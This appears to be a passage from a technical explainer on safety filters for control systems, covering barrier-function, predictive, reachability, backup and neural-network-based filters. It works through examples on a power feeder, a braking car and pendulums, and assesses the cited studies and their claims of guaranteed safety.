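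The minimum that any such condition must achieve comes from Nagumo's theorem of 1942, which Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues cite in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*. For a smooth h whose slope does not vanish at the boundary, the plant stays in the set if and only if ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere on the boundary. The barrier condition includes this requirement, since αh is zero there, and also makes the plant slow down gradually as it approaches the boundary. Nagumo's theorem has no general counterpart in discrete time, because a plant can jump over the boundary without ever being on it. On the feeder, for example, a command of 0.1 at e = 0.04 takes the voltage straight to 0.06.

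The condition also applies when the state is outside the set. At e = 0.07 the margin is −0.02, and a rate of 0.5 requires the margin to rise to at least −0.01, so the filter must reduce e to 0.06 or less.

### Finding the nearest safe command

In many models the command enters linearly: ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state. The rate of change of h is then ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u, and the barrier condition becomes a linear constraint on the command,

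a·u ≥ b, with a = ∇h·g(x) and b = −αh − ∇h·f(x).

The filter minimises ‖u − u_nom‖² under this constraint, where u_nom is the nominal command. This is a quadratic program (QP). With a single constraint and no limits on the command, it has a formula for its solution:

u = u_nom + a·max(0, b − a·u_nom)/‖a‖²

If the nominal command satisfies the constraint, the maximum is zero and the command doesn't change. Otherwise, the formula moves the command by the shortest distance that makes it safe, which is the projection onto the permitted commands. On the feeder, a is −0.2 and b is −0.01. The nominal command of 0.08 gives a·u_nom = −0.016, which is 0.006 below b. The correction is therefore −0.2 × 0.006/0.04 = −0.03, and the filtered command is 0.05.

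The same formula keeps bus B within its limit. Bus A is at 0.10 and B is at −0.05, exactly on its lower limit, and the nominal commands are −0.2 for A and 0 for B. B's voltage changes by 0.1 times A's command plus 0.2 times its own, so this sum must not be negative. The nearest safe pair of commands is −0.16 for A and 0.08 for B. B then stays at −0.05, while A falls to 0.076 instead of 0.06. B's command changes more because it has more effect on B's voltage. The filter needs measurements from both buses, whereas each policy used only one.

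The filter usually needs a numerical solver when there are several constraints or when the commands are limited, although some designers use a neural network to save time. Either way, the calculation covers only the present moment. The filter can change a command that would have been harmless, such as the 0.08 above, and making the smallest change now may require larger changes later.

### Why distance to the wall is not enough

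The feeder is an easy case because the command changes the margin directly. A car's accelerator and brakes change its distance from a wall only indirectly, by changing its speed. Suppose the car is at distance d from the wall and travelling towards it at speed v. Its command is the acceleration u, and its brakes can decelerate it at up to 8 metres per second squared.

If the designer chooses h = d, then ḣ = −v, which does not contain u. The barrier condition becomes v ≤ αd, which the present command cannot affect. With α = 1 per second and a speed of 40 metres per second, the condition holds at 60 metres, so the filter passes every command, even though the car needs 40²/(2 × 8) = 100 metres to stop and can no longer avoid a crash. Below 40 metres, the condition fails for every command.

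The relative degree of h is how many times one must differentiate h before the command u appears. It is 1 for the feeder's margin and 2 for the car's distance, since ḧ = −u. A common remedy is a higher-order barrier, which applies the condition twice. The designer defines h₁ = ḣ + α₁h = α₁d − v and requires ḣ₁ ≥ −α₂h₁. As long as h₁ stays nonnegative, the distance does too, and the new condition contains u.

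This remedy still does not account for the limits of the brakes. When h₁ is zero, the condition requires braking of at least α₁v. At 40 metres per second, the brakes can provide this only if α₁ is 0.2 or less, and keeping h₁ ≥ 0 then means the car stays at least 200 metres away, twice its stopping distance. A larger α₁ lets the car come closer but can require more braking than the brakes can provide.

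A better barrier subtracts the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2 × 8), which gives ḣ = −v(1 + u/8).

Full braking makes ḣ zero, so at least one permitted command always satisfies the condition inside the set. At 140 metres and 40 metres per second, the margin is 40 metres, and with α = 0.5 the filter requires braking of at least 4 metres per second squared. At the same speed, it lets the car hold its speed at 180 metres and requires full braking at 100 metres.

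In *Safety on the Fly*, Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025) obtain such barriers by simulating a chosen policy from the current state and taking the smallest margin along the path as h. For a car that brakes fully, h is the distance minus the stopping distance. They compared this method with a higher-order barrier on a simulated one-fifth-scale racing car. The racing controller alone had a crash rate of 0.80. The higher-order barrier reduced this to 0.15, even though it ignored command limits, and the simulated barrier reduced it to 0.12.

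### Planning a safe continuation

A predictive filter needs a model and a small terminal set in which the plant can certainly remain safe, such as the states in which a car is standing still. It does not need a formula for the safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) designed such a filter for reinforcement learning in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*. At each step, the filter searches for a sequence of N commands that keeps every planned state within the limits and ends in the terminal set. Among these sequences, it chooses one whose first command is closest to the nominal command. It sends only this first command, then measures the state again and replans.

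Suppose the car is 140 metres from the wall at 40 metres per second, the policy's command is to hold that speed, and the filter plans six one-second steps. Holding the speed for one second leaves 100 metres, exactly the distance the car needs to stop in five seconds of full braking. This plan is feasible, so the filter passes the nominal command. A second later, holding the speed again would leave only 60 metres, which is too short to stop in, so the filter brakes fully. The barrier filter with α = 0.5 would have started slowing the car 180 metres from the wall.

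The guarantee follows by induction. If a plan exists now, its remaining commands are still valid at the next step, and adding one command that keeps the plant in the terminal set makes a new full-length plan. The plant may never finish any of these plans. They only have to lead to safety, so they can be much simpler than the policy's task.

The planning horizon limits the permitted set. With three steps instead of six, the filter can plan a stop only from 24 metres per second or less, so it would not let the car go faster even on a clear road. A longer horizon removes this restriction but takes more computation.

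### Computing the largest safe set

Reachability filters do most of their work before the plant starts. For every state x, a program computes a value V(x), the smallest margin that the plant will ever have if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance as badly as possible. States with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set. The program works backwards in time:

V(x, now) = min{margin at x, max over u, min over w, of V(next state, one step later)},

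where w is the disturbance.

On the bus with the weak inverter, e rises by 0.01 in each of the three seconds after the sun returns, even with the best command. After the third second, the value is the margin, 0.05 − e. It is 0.04 − e one second earlier, 0.03 − e two seconds earlier, and 0.02 − e when the sun returns. The bus is therefore safe at that moment only if e is at most 0.02, the same threshold as before.

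The filter passes the nominal command if the value V at the next state would be nonnegative for every allowed disturbance, and otherwise sends the command that maximises V. Hsu and colleagues call this the "perfect" or "least-restrictive" filter, because it overrides only commands that would take the plant out of the largest safe set at the next step. However, if the policy keeps sending commands that lead out of the set, the filter's output can jump back and forth at the boundary. Where V is smooth, it is a valid barrier function, so a quadratic program (QP) can replace the abrupt switch with a gradual correction.

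### Checking a switch to a backup controller

A backup filter checks that a trusted controller could still keep the plant safe. The collision avoidance system that saved the F-16 is a backup filter. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions.

Model predictive shielding simulates the nominal policy for one update interval and the backup controller after that. If the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a terminal safe set, the filter passes the nominal command. Otherwise, it switches to the backup controller. If the model is exact, this switch is safe because the previous check already simulated it.

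The backup controller determines how early the filter intervenes. For the car at 40 metres per second, with updates every second and full braking as the backup, the filter intervenes when less than 140 metres remain, because the car travels 40 metres in the next second and needs another 100 to stop. If the backup brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 200 metres to stop, so the filter intervenes below 240 metres.

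A second method, gatekeeper, also considers later switches. It searches for the longest time the nominal policy can run and still be followed by a safe switch to the backup. This helps when a switch would be unsafe now but safe later. For example, a robot that enters a narrow passage may be unable to retreat from the middle but safe once it reaches the far end. Gatekeeper accepts every nominal command that model predictive shielding accepts, provided that gatekeeper's search includes the switching time that model predictive shielding uses.

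Backup barrier functions instead use the simulated backup to define the safe set, which contains all states from which the backup can keep the plant safe. A quadratic program (QP) then keeps the plant inside this set. The filter therefore adjusts the nominal command gradually and does not have to run the backup on the plant.

In one of Kim and colleagues' simulations, a robot had to travel along a hallway while a faster obstacle, as wide as the hallway, swept through it repeatedly. The only shelter was a pocket in the side wall. Gatekeeper left the nominal command unchanged 87.5% of the time, and the robot reached its goal. Model predictive shielding left it unchanged 55.3% of the time and the backup barrier function 28.8%. Under both of these filters, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. Gatekeeper's longer search took 10.9 milliseconds per step, against 1.3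 for model predictive shielding, but running the search's simulations in parallel reduced this to 1.3. These figures are averages over only five runs. Gatekeeper's advantage also depends on its search settings, because with a short horizon or widely spaced switching times it behaves almost like model predictive shielding.

### How the filters compare

Wabersich and colleagues tested several filters on the same simulated task of keeping an inverted pendulum within 0.3 radians of upright. The motor can hold the pendulum still only up to about 0.15 radians from upright, so much of the constraint set is unsafe. The nominal command was full torque in alternating directions for six seconds, and every filter kept the pendulum within its limits.

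The reachability filter had a far larger safe set than a simple switch to a linear controller, and its command jumped less. The barrier filter gave a smooth command but had a smaller safe set than the reachability filter. A predictive filter with a 20-step horizon also gave a smooth command, and its safe set was slightly larger than the reachability filter's, which included a small allowance for numerical error. It changed the nominal commands least overall but needed several orders of magnitude more computation during operation. With a two-step horizon, the predictive filter changed the nominal commands the most.

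All of them did much worse than an ideal filter that had every command in advance. The ideal filter overrode the commands briefly at the start, which put the pendulum in a position where every command after 1.8 seconds was safe. A real filter rarely has this information, so some unnecessary intervention is unavoidable.

| Filter | What the designer needs | Work at each step | Permitted set | Guarantee with an exact model |
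|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | A model in which the command enters linearly, and a valid barrier | A small QP | Depends on the barrier, often well below the maximum | Holds if a permitted command always meets the condition |
| Predictive | A model and a terminal safe set | An optimisation over the whole horizon | Approaches the maximum as the horizon grows | Holds from any state with a feasible plan |
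| Reachability | A model, disturbance bounds and a long computation in advance | A lookup and a comparison | The maximum, apart from numerical error | Holds for every disturbance within the bounds |
| Backup | A model, a backup controller and a terminal safe set | One or more simulations, sometimes with a QP | Depends on the backup and on when the filter may switch | Holds from any state that passes the check |

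A feeder with a simple linear model needs little more than a barrier function. Reachability is well suited to a small plant with severe disturbances. A backup filter is often the easiest to build for a large nonlinear plant, because engineers usually have an emergency manoeuvre already.

### When no command satisfies the constraints

A QP has no solution if its constraints contradict one another. Suppose that only bus A has a working inverter, A is at 0.10, B is at −0.05 and the barrier rate is 0.5. A must fall to 0.075 or lower, which requires a command of −0.125 or below, but B must not fall, which requires a command of 0 or above. No command meets both requirements, so a filter without a rule for this case has no useful command to send when the feeder most needs one.

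When no command satisfies both constraints, one option is to add a slack variable, a nonnegative number that relaxes a constraint but adds a large penalty to the objective. If the designer relaxes B's constraint, the filter sends −0.125 and B falls to −0.0625. If the designer relaxes A's instead, the filter sends 0 and A stays at 0.10. The designer has to decide in advance which violation does less harm. Wabersich and colleagues note that, with a large enough penalty, the slack is nonzero only when a violation is unavoidable, so the relaxed filter should behave like the strict one whenever the strict one has a solution.

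A predictive filter can also fall back on its last good plan. When Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 filter finds no new plan of full length, it looks for a shorter one, which exists because the rest of the last good plan is still valid. If the shortened plan runs out, a controller for the terminal set takes over. This works as long as the plant has followed the model. Slack and old plans both respond to infeasibility without removing its cause. For a barrier filter, the best protection is to check beforehand that the barrier condition can be met within the command limits, as it can for the stopping-distance barrier. Wabersich and colleagues say that finding such barriers systematically is an open problem.

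### Plants with many state variables

Reachability is hardest to compute when the plant has many state variables. For the two-variable pendulum, the program evaluated a grid of 101 by 201 points, about 20,000, in roughly a minute on a laptop. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables, as does the number of cells in a stability check, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for general nonlinear plants at six variables. Splitting the plant into smaller subsystems can raise that limit. Neural networks can approximate the value for larger plants, but their errors undermine the guarantee.

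Predictive and backup filters avoid the grid because they check only paths that start from the present state. Knoedler and colleagues applied simulated barriers, which do the same, to an F-16 model with 16 state variables. The QP in their method stays the same size however long the simulation is, whereas a predictive filter's computation typically grows with the cube of the horizon length.

The simulation must be long enough to include the danger. On a simulated Segway with a five-second horizon, some unsafe states were classified as safe, and the filter then failed to prevent violations. A ten-second horizon gave nearly the same safe region as a thirty-second one. For a general plant, there is no simple way to know the required horizon in advance unless the chosen policy brings the plant to a known safe state within a fixed time.

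### Disturbances

Most of the filters so far rely on a model that predicts the next state exactly. If sunshine can raise the feeder's voltage by up to 0.004 per second, the filter has to subtract this from the rise it allows. At e = 0.03 with a barrier rate of 0.5, the command may then raise e by only 0.006, and the largest safe command falls from 0.05 to 0.03. Without this subtraction, the voltage can exceed its limit, but by less than 0.004/0.5 = 0.008, because the barrier condition requires a faster return the further e goes outside.

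Predictive filters handle disturbances by planning with tighter limits. The filter surrounds each planned state with a region, or tube, that contains the true state despite the disturbance, and the whole tube has to stay within the limits. The tube usually widens along the plan because errors accumulate. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's version for learned models, the tube contains the true path with a probability that the designer chooses, so the safety guarantee is also probabilistic.

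Knoedler and colleagues simulate many random disturbances and use the worst result. They tested this on a small quadcopter with an obstacle in its path, simulating 64 disturbances per step and running the filter 100 times a second on a laptop. On six planned flights, the quadcopter collided every time with a filter that assumed a perfect model, and never with the filter that simulated disturbances. The perfect-model filter was safe only with a low barrier rate, and it is hard to know beforehand how low the rate has to be. Sampling can still miss the worst disturbance, so these results are strong practical evidence but not a proof of safety.

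Filters that assume a fixed bound at every instant can be too cautious when disturbances are strong but brief. If a cloud can move the voltage by 0.012 in one second, a filter that allows for this every second will find no safe state for an inverter that can counter only 0.01 per second. *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) bounds the total disturbance instead. It computes the smallest total disturbance that could cause a failure while a fallback policy is in control. At e = 0.03 with the inverter idle, for example, the disturbances have to add up to 0.02 before the voltage crosses its upper limit.

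In the simplest version, the nominal policy runs while this value exceeds a chosen budget, and the fallback runs otherwise. This prevents failure if the disturbance has less total effort than the budget. Before the plant could fail, the value would have to fall to the budget, and the fallback would be in control from the last moment the two were equal. Causing a failure from there would take at least the whole budget. Only effort after that moment counts, so a plant that recovers between clouds has the full budget available for the next one.

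This filter had the highest safety rate of those that So and colleagues tested on a four-legged robot, which had to avoid a drone turning unexpectedly towards it. A filter trained against disturbances with a fixed bound came second. The proof applies to the exact value, but the experiments used a neural network's estimate of it.

### What happens between samples

A digital filter measures the plant at intervals and holds each command until the next measurement, so a condition that is safe in continuous time can fail. With α = 3 per second, the continuous condition at e = 0.03 allows commands up to 0.3. Holding a command of 0.3 for a full second takes e to 0.09. On this feeder, the barrier rate α times the sampling interval must be at most 1, so the same α would be safe with samples every third of a second or faster. The discrete-time condition avoids this failure because it uses the predicted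 voltage at the next sample.

Even if a filter correctly predicts that the system will be safe at the next sample, the system may become unsafe before then. A drone that flies at 10 metres per second and samples its position every tenth of a second moves a metre between samples, so it could hit a wall half a metre thick even though every sampled position is clear of it. Hsu and colleagues warn that designers must also check safety between time steps. Designers can sample faster, enlarge the obstacle by the distance the drone can cover between samples, or use barrier conditions that bound the motion over the whole interval.

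Delay in computing or carrying out a command has a similar effect. If the brakes respond after 0.2 seconds, a car at 40 metres per second travels 8 metres before it starts to slow, and the filter has to include that distance in the stopping distance. Unmodelled delays are harder to handle. In a test by So and colleagues, six simulated robots had to swap places while their motors lagged behind the commands, although the training had included no lag. The group's filter kept the best balance between avoiding collisions and reaching the goals as the lag grew. The filter built for a fixed disturbance bound did well at moderate lag but deteriorated sharply beyond that.

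Time steps can also distort a simulated barrier. Knoedler and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that brakes at 1 metre per second squared from a speed of 1.3 metres per second and stops after 0.845 metres. A simulation with one-second steps puts the furthest point at 0.8 metres, which is close. But the QP also uses the rate at which this distance grows with speed. The simulation gives a rate of 1 instead of 1.3, because a small change in speed does not change the step at which the vehicle is furthest forward. Fitting a smooth curve through the simulated points removes the error in this example and greatly reduces it in others.

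### Getting back into the safe set

An unexpected gust or a bad starting state can put the plant outside the safe set before the filter can act. A barrier filter then drives the plant back into the set if the commands are strong enough, but a predictive filter may find no plan from outside the set that respects every limit.

Slack variables make planning possible again, but they do not ensure a recovery. Suppose the best plan includes a violation three steps ahead. One second later, the violation in that plan is two steps ahead, and the total violation is unchanged. Nothing forces the next plan to reduce that total, so the filter could keep postponing the recovery.

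*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) solves this by using stricter limits for later steps in the plan. On the feeder, the upper limit could fall by 0.001 for each planned step. A planned voltage of 0.06 three steps ahead exceeds its limit of 0.047 by 0.013. A second later, the same voltage is two steps ahead, where it exceeds the limit of 0.048 by 0.012. The total violation therefore shrinks even if the plan stays the same. A barrier function for the terminal set, with a large weight in the objective, ensures progress when the plan cannot yet reach that set.

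At each step, the method first finds the smallest total violation that any plan can achieve. It then chooses the command closest to the nominal one from the plans that stay within the violations making up that total. This minimum is zero inside a slightly reduced safe set and positive outside it, where Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that it decreases at every step. It acts as a Lyapunov function for the return to safety and is also a barrier function, which gives the method its name.

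In simulations of an unstable linear plant and a car that started outside its lane limits or at a dangerous angle, every path shown returned to the safe set. The proof guarantees this return only from within a bounded region around the set, and only if no further disturbance arrives. The limits on steering and braking still apply during the recovery, so the car may remain outside its lane for a while and could collide with something before it returns.

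## Can a neural network do the filter's computation without losing the guarantee?

Most of the filters described so far solve an optimisation problem at every control step. A feeder that adjusts its inverters every few seconds leaves plenty of time for this, but an electric motor does not. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, tested a filter on a motor drive that needs a new command every 150 microseconds. On a simulated chain of five pendulums, another of their test systems, a standard solver took an average of 3.4 milliseconds per command, more than 20 times the motor drive's interval.

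Besides being slow, the solver may stop at a poor answer if the plant is nonlinear and the barrier function is itself a neural network, because the set of permitted commands can then have an irregular shape. The filter also needs a model. On the one-bus feeder, it can cut a command of 0.08 to 0.05 only because its model includes the gain of 0.2, and a utility may not have exact data for its local lines. Without at least a bound on the gain, the filter cannot guarantee safety, because near a limit even a tiny command is unsafe if the gain is large enough.

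A neural network is a natural candidate for the filter's computation because it takes a short, fixed time to evaluate and can learn from measurements. However, a trained network is usually only approximately right, and even a small error can violate a hard limit. How much of the guarantee remains depends on which part of the computation the network performs.

### Scaling the command instead of projecting it

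Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, keep the full guarantee by building the safe set into the last step of the policy. The network outputs a list v of numbers, which a suitable output function can keep between −1 and 1. A formula called the gauge map then rescales v to fit inside the set of safe commands.

Suppose this set, Q, consists of all commands w that satisfy the linear limits Fᵢ·w ≤ gᵢ, and that it has zero in its interior. The gauge function measures the size of v relative to the edge of Q in the same direction:

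γ_Q(v) = maxᵢ (Fᵢ·v / gᵢ)

It equals 1 on the edge of Q and 0.5 halfway there. The gauge map is

G(v) = (‖v‖∞ / γ_Q(v))·v,

where ‖v‖∞ is the largest entry of v, ignoring signs.

Suppose two inverters may send commands of up to 0.2 and 0.4 in either direction, and the network outputs (1, 0.5). The gauge function is the larger of 1/0.2 and 0.5/0.4, which is 5. The largest entry is 1, so the gauge map multiplies the output by 1/5 and gives (0.2, 0.1), which keeps the original two-to-one ratio between the commands. Projection would cut each command to its own limit and give (0.2, 0.4), changing the ratio to one to two.

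The gauge map turns an output of (0.5, 0.25) into (0.1, 0.05), halfway to the edge. Every safe command corresponds to exactly one network output, whereas projection sends many different outputs to the same point on the edge. But the gauge map also changes commands that were already safe. It turns (0.1, 0.05) into (0.02, 0.01), so an engineer can't simply attach it to a finished policy and has to train the network with the map in place.

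The safe commands at a given state may not include zero. A bus that is already too high, for instance, may need a negative command. Tabas and Zhang therefore measure every command from that of a trusted linear controller, Kx, which is always safe:

command = Kx + G(v), with G computed for the safe set shifted by −Kx.

On the one-bus feeder at e = 0.03, the voltage stays within its limits for any command between −0.4 and 0.1. If the trusted controller is u = −4e, its command is −0.12, and subtracting this from the safe range gives a shifted set from −0.28 to 0.22. A network output of 1 gives a command of −0.12 + 0.22 = 0.1, which takes the voltage to its upper limit. An output of 0.5 gives −0.01. An output of −1 gives −0.4, which takes the voltage to its lower limit, and no output can take the voltage outside these limits.

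If the plant has disturbances, the designer first computes a set S of states that the linear controller can keep the plant inside despite any disturbance within a stated bound. A command is safe if the next state is in S for every such disturbance. Because the plant is linear, the worst disturbance tightens each limit by a fixed amount, so the safe commands still form a set with linear limits and the formula still applies. The guarantee holds for any network weights, even untrained ones.

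Tabas and Zhang tested the method on frequency control in a simulated grid with nine buses, three generators, three controllable sources and three randomly varying loads. Rotor angles were allowed to deviate by at most 0.1 radians. Their policy stayed within this limit throughout training and in the reported test, and its running cost was lower than the linear controller's. An ordinary network trained with a penalty for violations exceeded the limit at first, learned to stay within it, and then exceeded it again in a test.

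For S, Tabas and Zhang look for the largest set that a linear controller can protect. A nonlinear controller might protect more states, but their policy can't use those states. The disturbance bound must also cover the linear model's errors, which makes S smaller still. Tabas and Zhang leave changes in the grid's layout and decentralised control to future work.

### Trying a short list of corrections

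A network can also correct a command without a solver by listing the points where the answer could lie. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this in the network's last layer. If the raw command satisfies every constraint, the layer passes it on. Otherwise, the layer generates candidates by moving the command onto each constraint's boundary and onto each corner where several boundaries meet. It discards the candidates that violate any constraint and outputs the remaining one closest to the raw command.

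Suppose the raw command is (1, 0.5) and the limits are 0.2 and 0.4. Moving the command to a single boundary gives points such as (0.2, 0.5) and (1, 0.4), which each violate the other limit. The corner (0.2, 0.4) satisfies both limits and is the closest safe candidate. If a safe command exists, at least one candidate is safe.

With ten constraints and five commands, the layer has to check 262 candidates. The group's earlier version also checked every intermediate combination of boundaries, which would bring the total to 637.

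Zhao and colleagues train a second network alongside the controller to choose the barrier rate at each state. Varying the rate does not weaken the limit, because the barrier condition at the boundary is the same for every rate. The rate only changes how early the controller has to slow down.

In the simulation, a robot had to steer around three obstacles, and the test measured how far its commands deviated from the nominal ones. With a fixed barrier rate of 0.1, the QP filter was so cautious that the robot never reached its goal. With a fixed rate of 10, the robot reached it with a deviation of 379. Learning the controller and the rate together reduced the deviation to 226 on average without any violations, although it varied widely over five training runs. This method was modestly faster than the QP, taking 11.3 seconds for the whole test compared with 13.6. A plain network took only 0.44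 seconds but violated a constraint in 2.7% of cases.

The proof assumes that the barrier function is valid and that some permitted command satisfies all the constraints at every state, whatever barrier rate the network chooses. If the learned rate makes the constraints conflict, every candidate fails and the layer has no safe command to output. The proof is also in continuous time, so on a digital controller a high learned rate could cause the same overshoot between samples as a badly chosen fixed rate.

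### Giving the solver an easier problem

For a small plant, the filter's QP can be solved before the plant starts. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues did this for the motor drive, whose model has two state variables. They solved the QP for all relevant states and nominal commands, which produced 127 regions with a simple formula in each. While running, the drive only has to find the right region and apply its formula, which takes at most 28 microseconds. This gives the exact solution of the QP, so the filter keeps its guarantee without needing a neural network. However, the number of regions can grow very quickly with the size of the problem, so this is not a general solution for large plants.

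On a feeder, the main simplification is to the grid model. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *SAVER*, place a projection after a policy from reinforcement learning. It predicts the voltages with the same kind of linear approximation as the voltage stability proof, here written as

v = v₀ + Rp + Xq,

where R does for the active power p what X does for the reactive power q. At each step, a solver finds the values of q closest to the policy's output that keep every predicted voltage within 5% of nominal. The correction formula for a single constraint is not enough here, because several buses often reach their limits together.

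Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated 13-bus feeder with real demand data from California. The controller acted every six seconds, and the test had 14,420 samples, about the number of six-second steps in a day. The learned policy alone let voltages leave their permitted band in 10.82% of samples. With the projection, this fell to 0.01%, or one or two samples, while average reactive power rose from 1.54 to 1.83 kilovars.

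The projection about doubled the computing time, from 9 to 19 milliseconds, but that is still a tiny fraction of six seconds and clearly fast enough for real-time voltage control. *DistFlow Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Voltage Magnitude Regulation in Distribution Networks* argues that model-based methods are too slow for this, which may be true of a full optimisation of a large grid.

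Chen and colleagues say their method guarantees safe voltages, which slightly overstates their results. They suggest that the remaining failures come either from the linear approximation or from cases where the inverters cannot correct the voltage at all. Although the policy in *SAVER* can learn without a grid model, its filter needs the matrices R and X. Chen and colleagues propose estimating both from past measurements, but leave for later work how much to tighten the voltage limits to allow for estimation errors.

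*Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (2021) bounds the errors of the linear approximation and shrinks the permitted set accordingly, so that every command in the smaller set also keeps voltages within their limits under the full equations. This doesn't help with the other kind of failure, because shrinking the set doesn't give an inverter more capacity.

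Nonlinear plants need a different simplification. An ordinary barrier filter has to predict the next state for each command it considers and then evaluate the barrier function there. He, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *State-action control barrier functions*, instead train a network to estimate the result directly from the state and the command. They write this function as

Q(x, u) = q₁(x) + q₂(x)·u + uᵀQ₃(x)u,

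and treat a command as safe if Q is zero or negative, which is the opposite sign convention from h. Neural networks supply the three coefficients, which can depend on the state in complicated ways. For any given state, though, Q is a flat or bowl-shaped function of the command, because the design keeps uᵀQ₃(x)u from being negative. The filter evaluates the networks once and then solves a small convex problem, in which any solution that is best among its neighbours is also the best overall.

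For the upper limit on the one-bus feeder, the exact function is Q = (e − 0.05) + 0.2u. The networks would only have to learn the coefficients e − 0.05 and 0.2, and the quadratic term would be zero.

In He and colleagues' tests on a pendulum, this filter took about 1 millisecond per command, compared with 2.3 for an ordinary learned barrier and 38 for a predictive controller. It also needs no separate plant model after training. They think this might make it possible to build filters for plants without known equations, though their training data came from a known model. Because the learned function must be quadratic, the error will be larger if the true function depends on the command in a more complicated way. The solver finds the right answer to the learned problem, so safety depends on how far that problem can be from the true one.

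### When a network replaces the model or the solver

A neural network can replace either the grid model or the solver in a projection filter. In the first case, it predicts the voltages that each command would cause, and a solver finds a command whose predicted voltages are within limits. In the second, it maps the nominal command directly to a corrected one.

An error in a learned solver is easier to catch than an error in a learned model. The filter can check whether the solver's corrected command satisfies the known constraints, which takes much less computation than solving the problem. If the learned model is wrong, the solver gives a precise answer to the wrong problem, and nobody finds out until the plant responds.

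*DNN Assisted Projection Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Control* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies this general idea to distribution grids, using a deep neural network to assist the projection. *Publications by Mengfan Zhang*, a list from the Swedish university KTH, also includes a related 2024 paper on decentralised control, in which several learning agents control the inverters. According to Nanowerk's *AI protects power grid from fluctuations caused by renewables and EVs*, KTH's demonstration on laboratory hardware was for this second paper.

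Enlit World's *Open-source AI to protect power grids from DER fluctuations* reports that the decentralised method gives "guaranteed 100% safety" without real-time communication. Cuthrell's (2024) *Deep Learning AI Targets Renewable Voltage Instability* reports no voltage violations on a modified version of a standard 33-bus test network. In the hardware test on a small laboratory power grid at KTH, the method responded quickly and kept the voltage within the required limits. KTH itself describes this test more cautiously, as a test of part of the solution.

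The two press accounts explain the guarantee differently. Enlit World describes a projection onto constraints from the physics of the grid, while Cuthrell attributes the guarantee to training that restricts the agents to safe commands. An exact projection during operation protects the grid from any command the agents produce, as long as the constraints describe the real grid. Training alone cannot guarantee this protection in conditions the agents have never encountered, as Tabas and Zhang's penalty-trained network showed.

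The task is harder without communication. Suppose the two buses that share half of their line are both at 0.04. Each inverter could safely send a command of 0.05 if the other did nothing, since this would raise its own bus to 0.05. If both send 0.05, each command also raises the neighbouring bus by 0.005, and both buses end at 0.055. Limiting both commands to 0.033 in this situation, by a rule set in advance, would prevent this, but it would also restrict each inverter when its neighbour is idle. A decentralised guarantee needs some such rule, and the rule depends on X.

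A claim of 100% safety also has to exclude conditions in which the inverters are too weak to correct the voltage, unless the system has another remedy, such as reducing solar output.

A test without violations also cannot establish that the failure rate is exactly zero. Suppose a filter passed 14,420 independent samples, the number in Chen and colleagues' test, without a violation. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.02%, or three violations a day with a command every six seconds. The hardware test makes the KTH results more convincing than simulation alone would. The results are good evidence that the method works under the tested conditions, but they do not justify a promise of 100% safety on any real feeder.

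### How a small error becomes a breach

Suppose a network on the one-bus feeder always predicts a voltage 0.001 too low. This makes no difference in the middle of the band, but near the upper limit the filter behaves as if the limit were 0.051 instead of 0.05. With a barrier rate of 1 and a policy that keeps pushing the voltage up, the voltage can go straight to 0.051.

A lower barrier rate only delays this. At a rate of 0.5, a voltage that starts at 0.03 can rise to 0.0405, then to about 0.0458, 0.0484, 0.0497 and, on the fifth step, 0.0503. Every step satisfies the learned condition as the voltage approaches 0.051.

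A projection filter is especially sensitive to such errors. Whenever it intervenes, it moves the command to the edge of the permitted set, so a network that places the edge slightly too far out will output an unsafe command. A network can have a very small average error and still cause a violation in many of the cases where the filter intervenes.

He and colleagues calculate how much margin is enough. Let Δ be the largest possible error in the learned function. If the filter uses no extra margin and keeps finding a permitted command, the plant can exceed its limit by at most Δ. Tightening the limit by Δ before training prevents this breach, but the error may still let the plant drift into a state where the filter can't find any command that satisfies the learned constraint.

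To prevent this, He and colleagues train the network on a barrier for which, from every state in the safe set, some command leaves a margin of at least λ at the next step. The network may underestimate this margin by up to Δ, so the filter requires an estimated margin of only λ − Δ, which at least one command is certain to meet. The network may also overestimate the margin of the command that the filter chooses by up to Δ. The true margin is then at least λ − 2Δ, so the plant stays safe if λ is at least 2Δ.

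For the feeder with Δ = 0.001, the required margin is 0.002. If the plant model is also wrong, the designer has to add the largest error in the predicted next state, multiplied by the barrier's maximum slope. That slope is 1 for the feeder, so a model error of 0.003 would raise the required margin to 0.005.

The simulations show how much the margin matters. He and colleagues used a pendulum between elastic walls and started it from 551 states near the edge of the safe set. A suitable controller could avoid a violation from any of these states. They applied several filters to the outputs of three policies. One was a network that imitated a predictive controller, one was trained with a form of reinforcement learning, and one was a linear quadratic regulator. The table gives the share of runs without a violation.

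| Filter | Imitation policy | Reinforcement learning policy | Linear policy | Time per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 36.7% | 57.0% | 0.02 ms |
| Ordinary learned barrier, no margin | 63.5% | 39.9% | 57.2% | 2.3–2.4 ms |
| Quadratic state-action barrier, no margin | 70.1% | 47.2% | 65.5% | 0.9–1.1 ms |
| Quadratic state-action barrier, tightened limits | 98.7% | 98.7% | 92.9% | 1.0 ms |
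| Quadratic state-action barrier, room to spare at each step | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.9–1.0 ms |
| Unrestricted state-action barrier, room to spare at each step | 96.9% | 92.2% | 94.6% | 2.0–3.0 ms |

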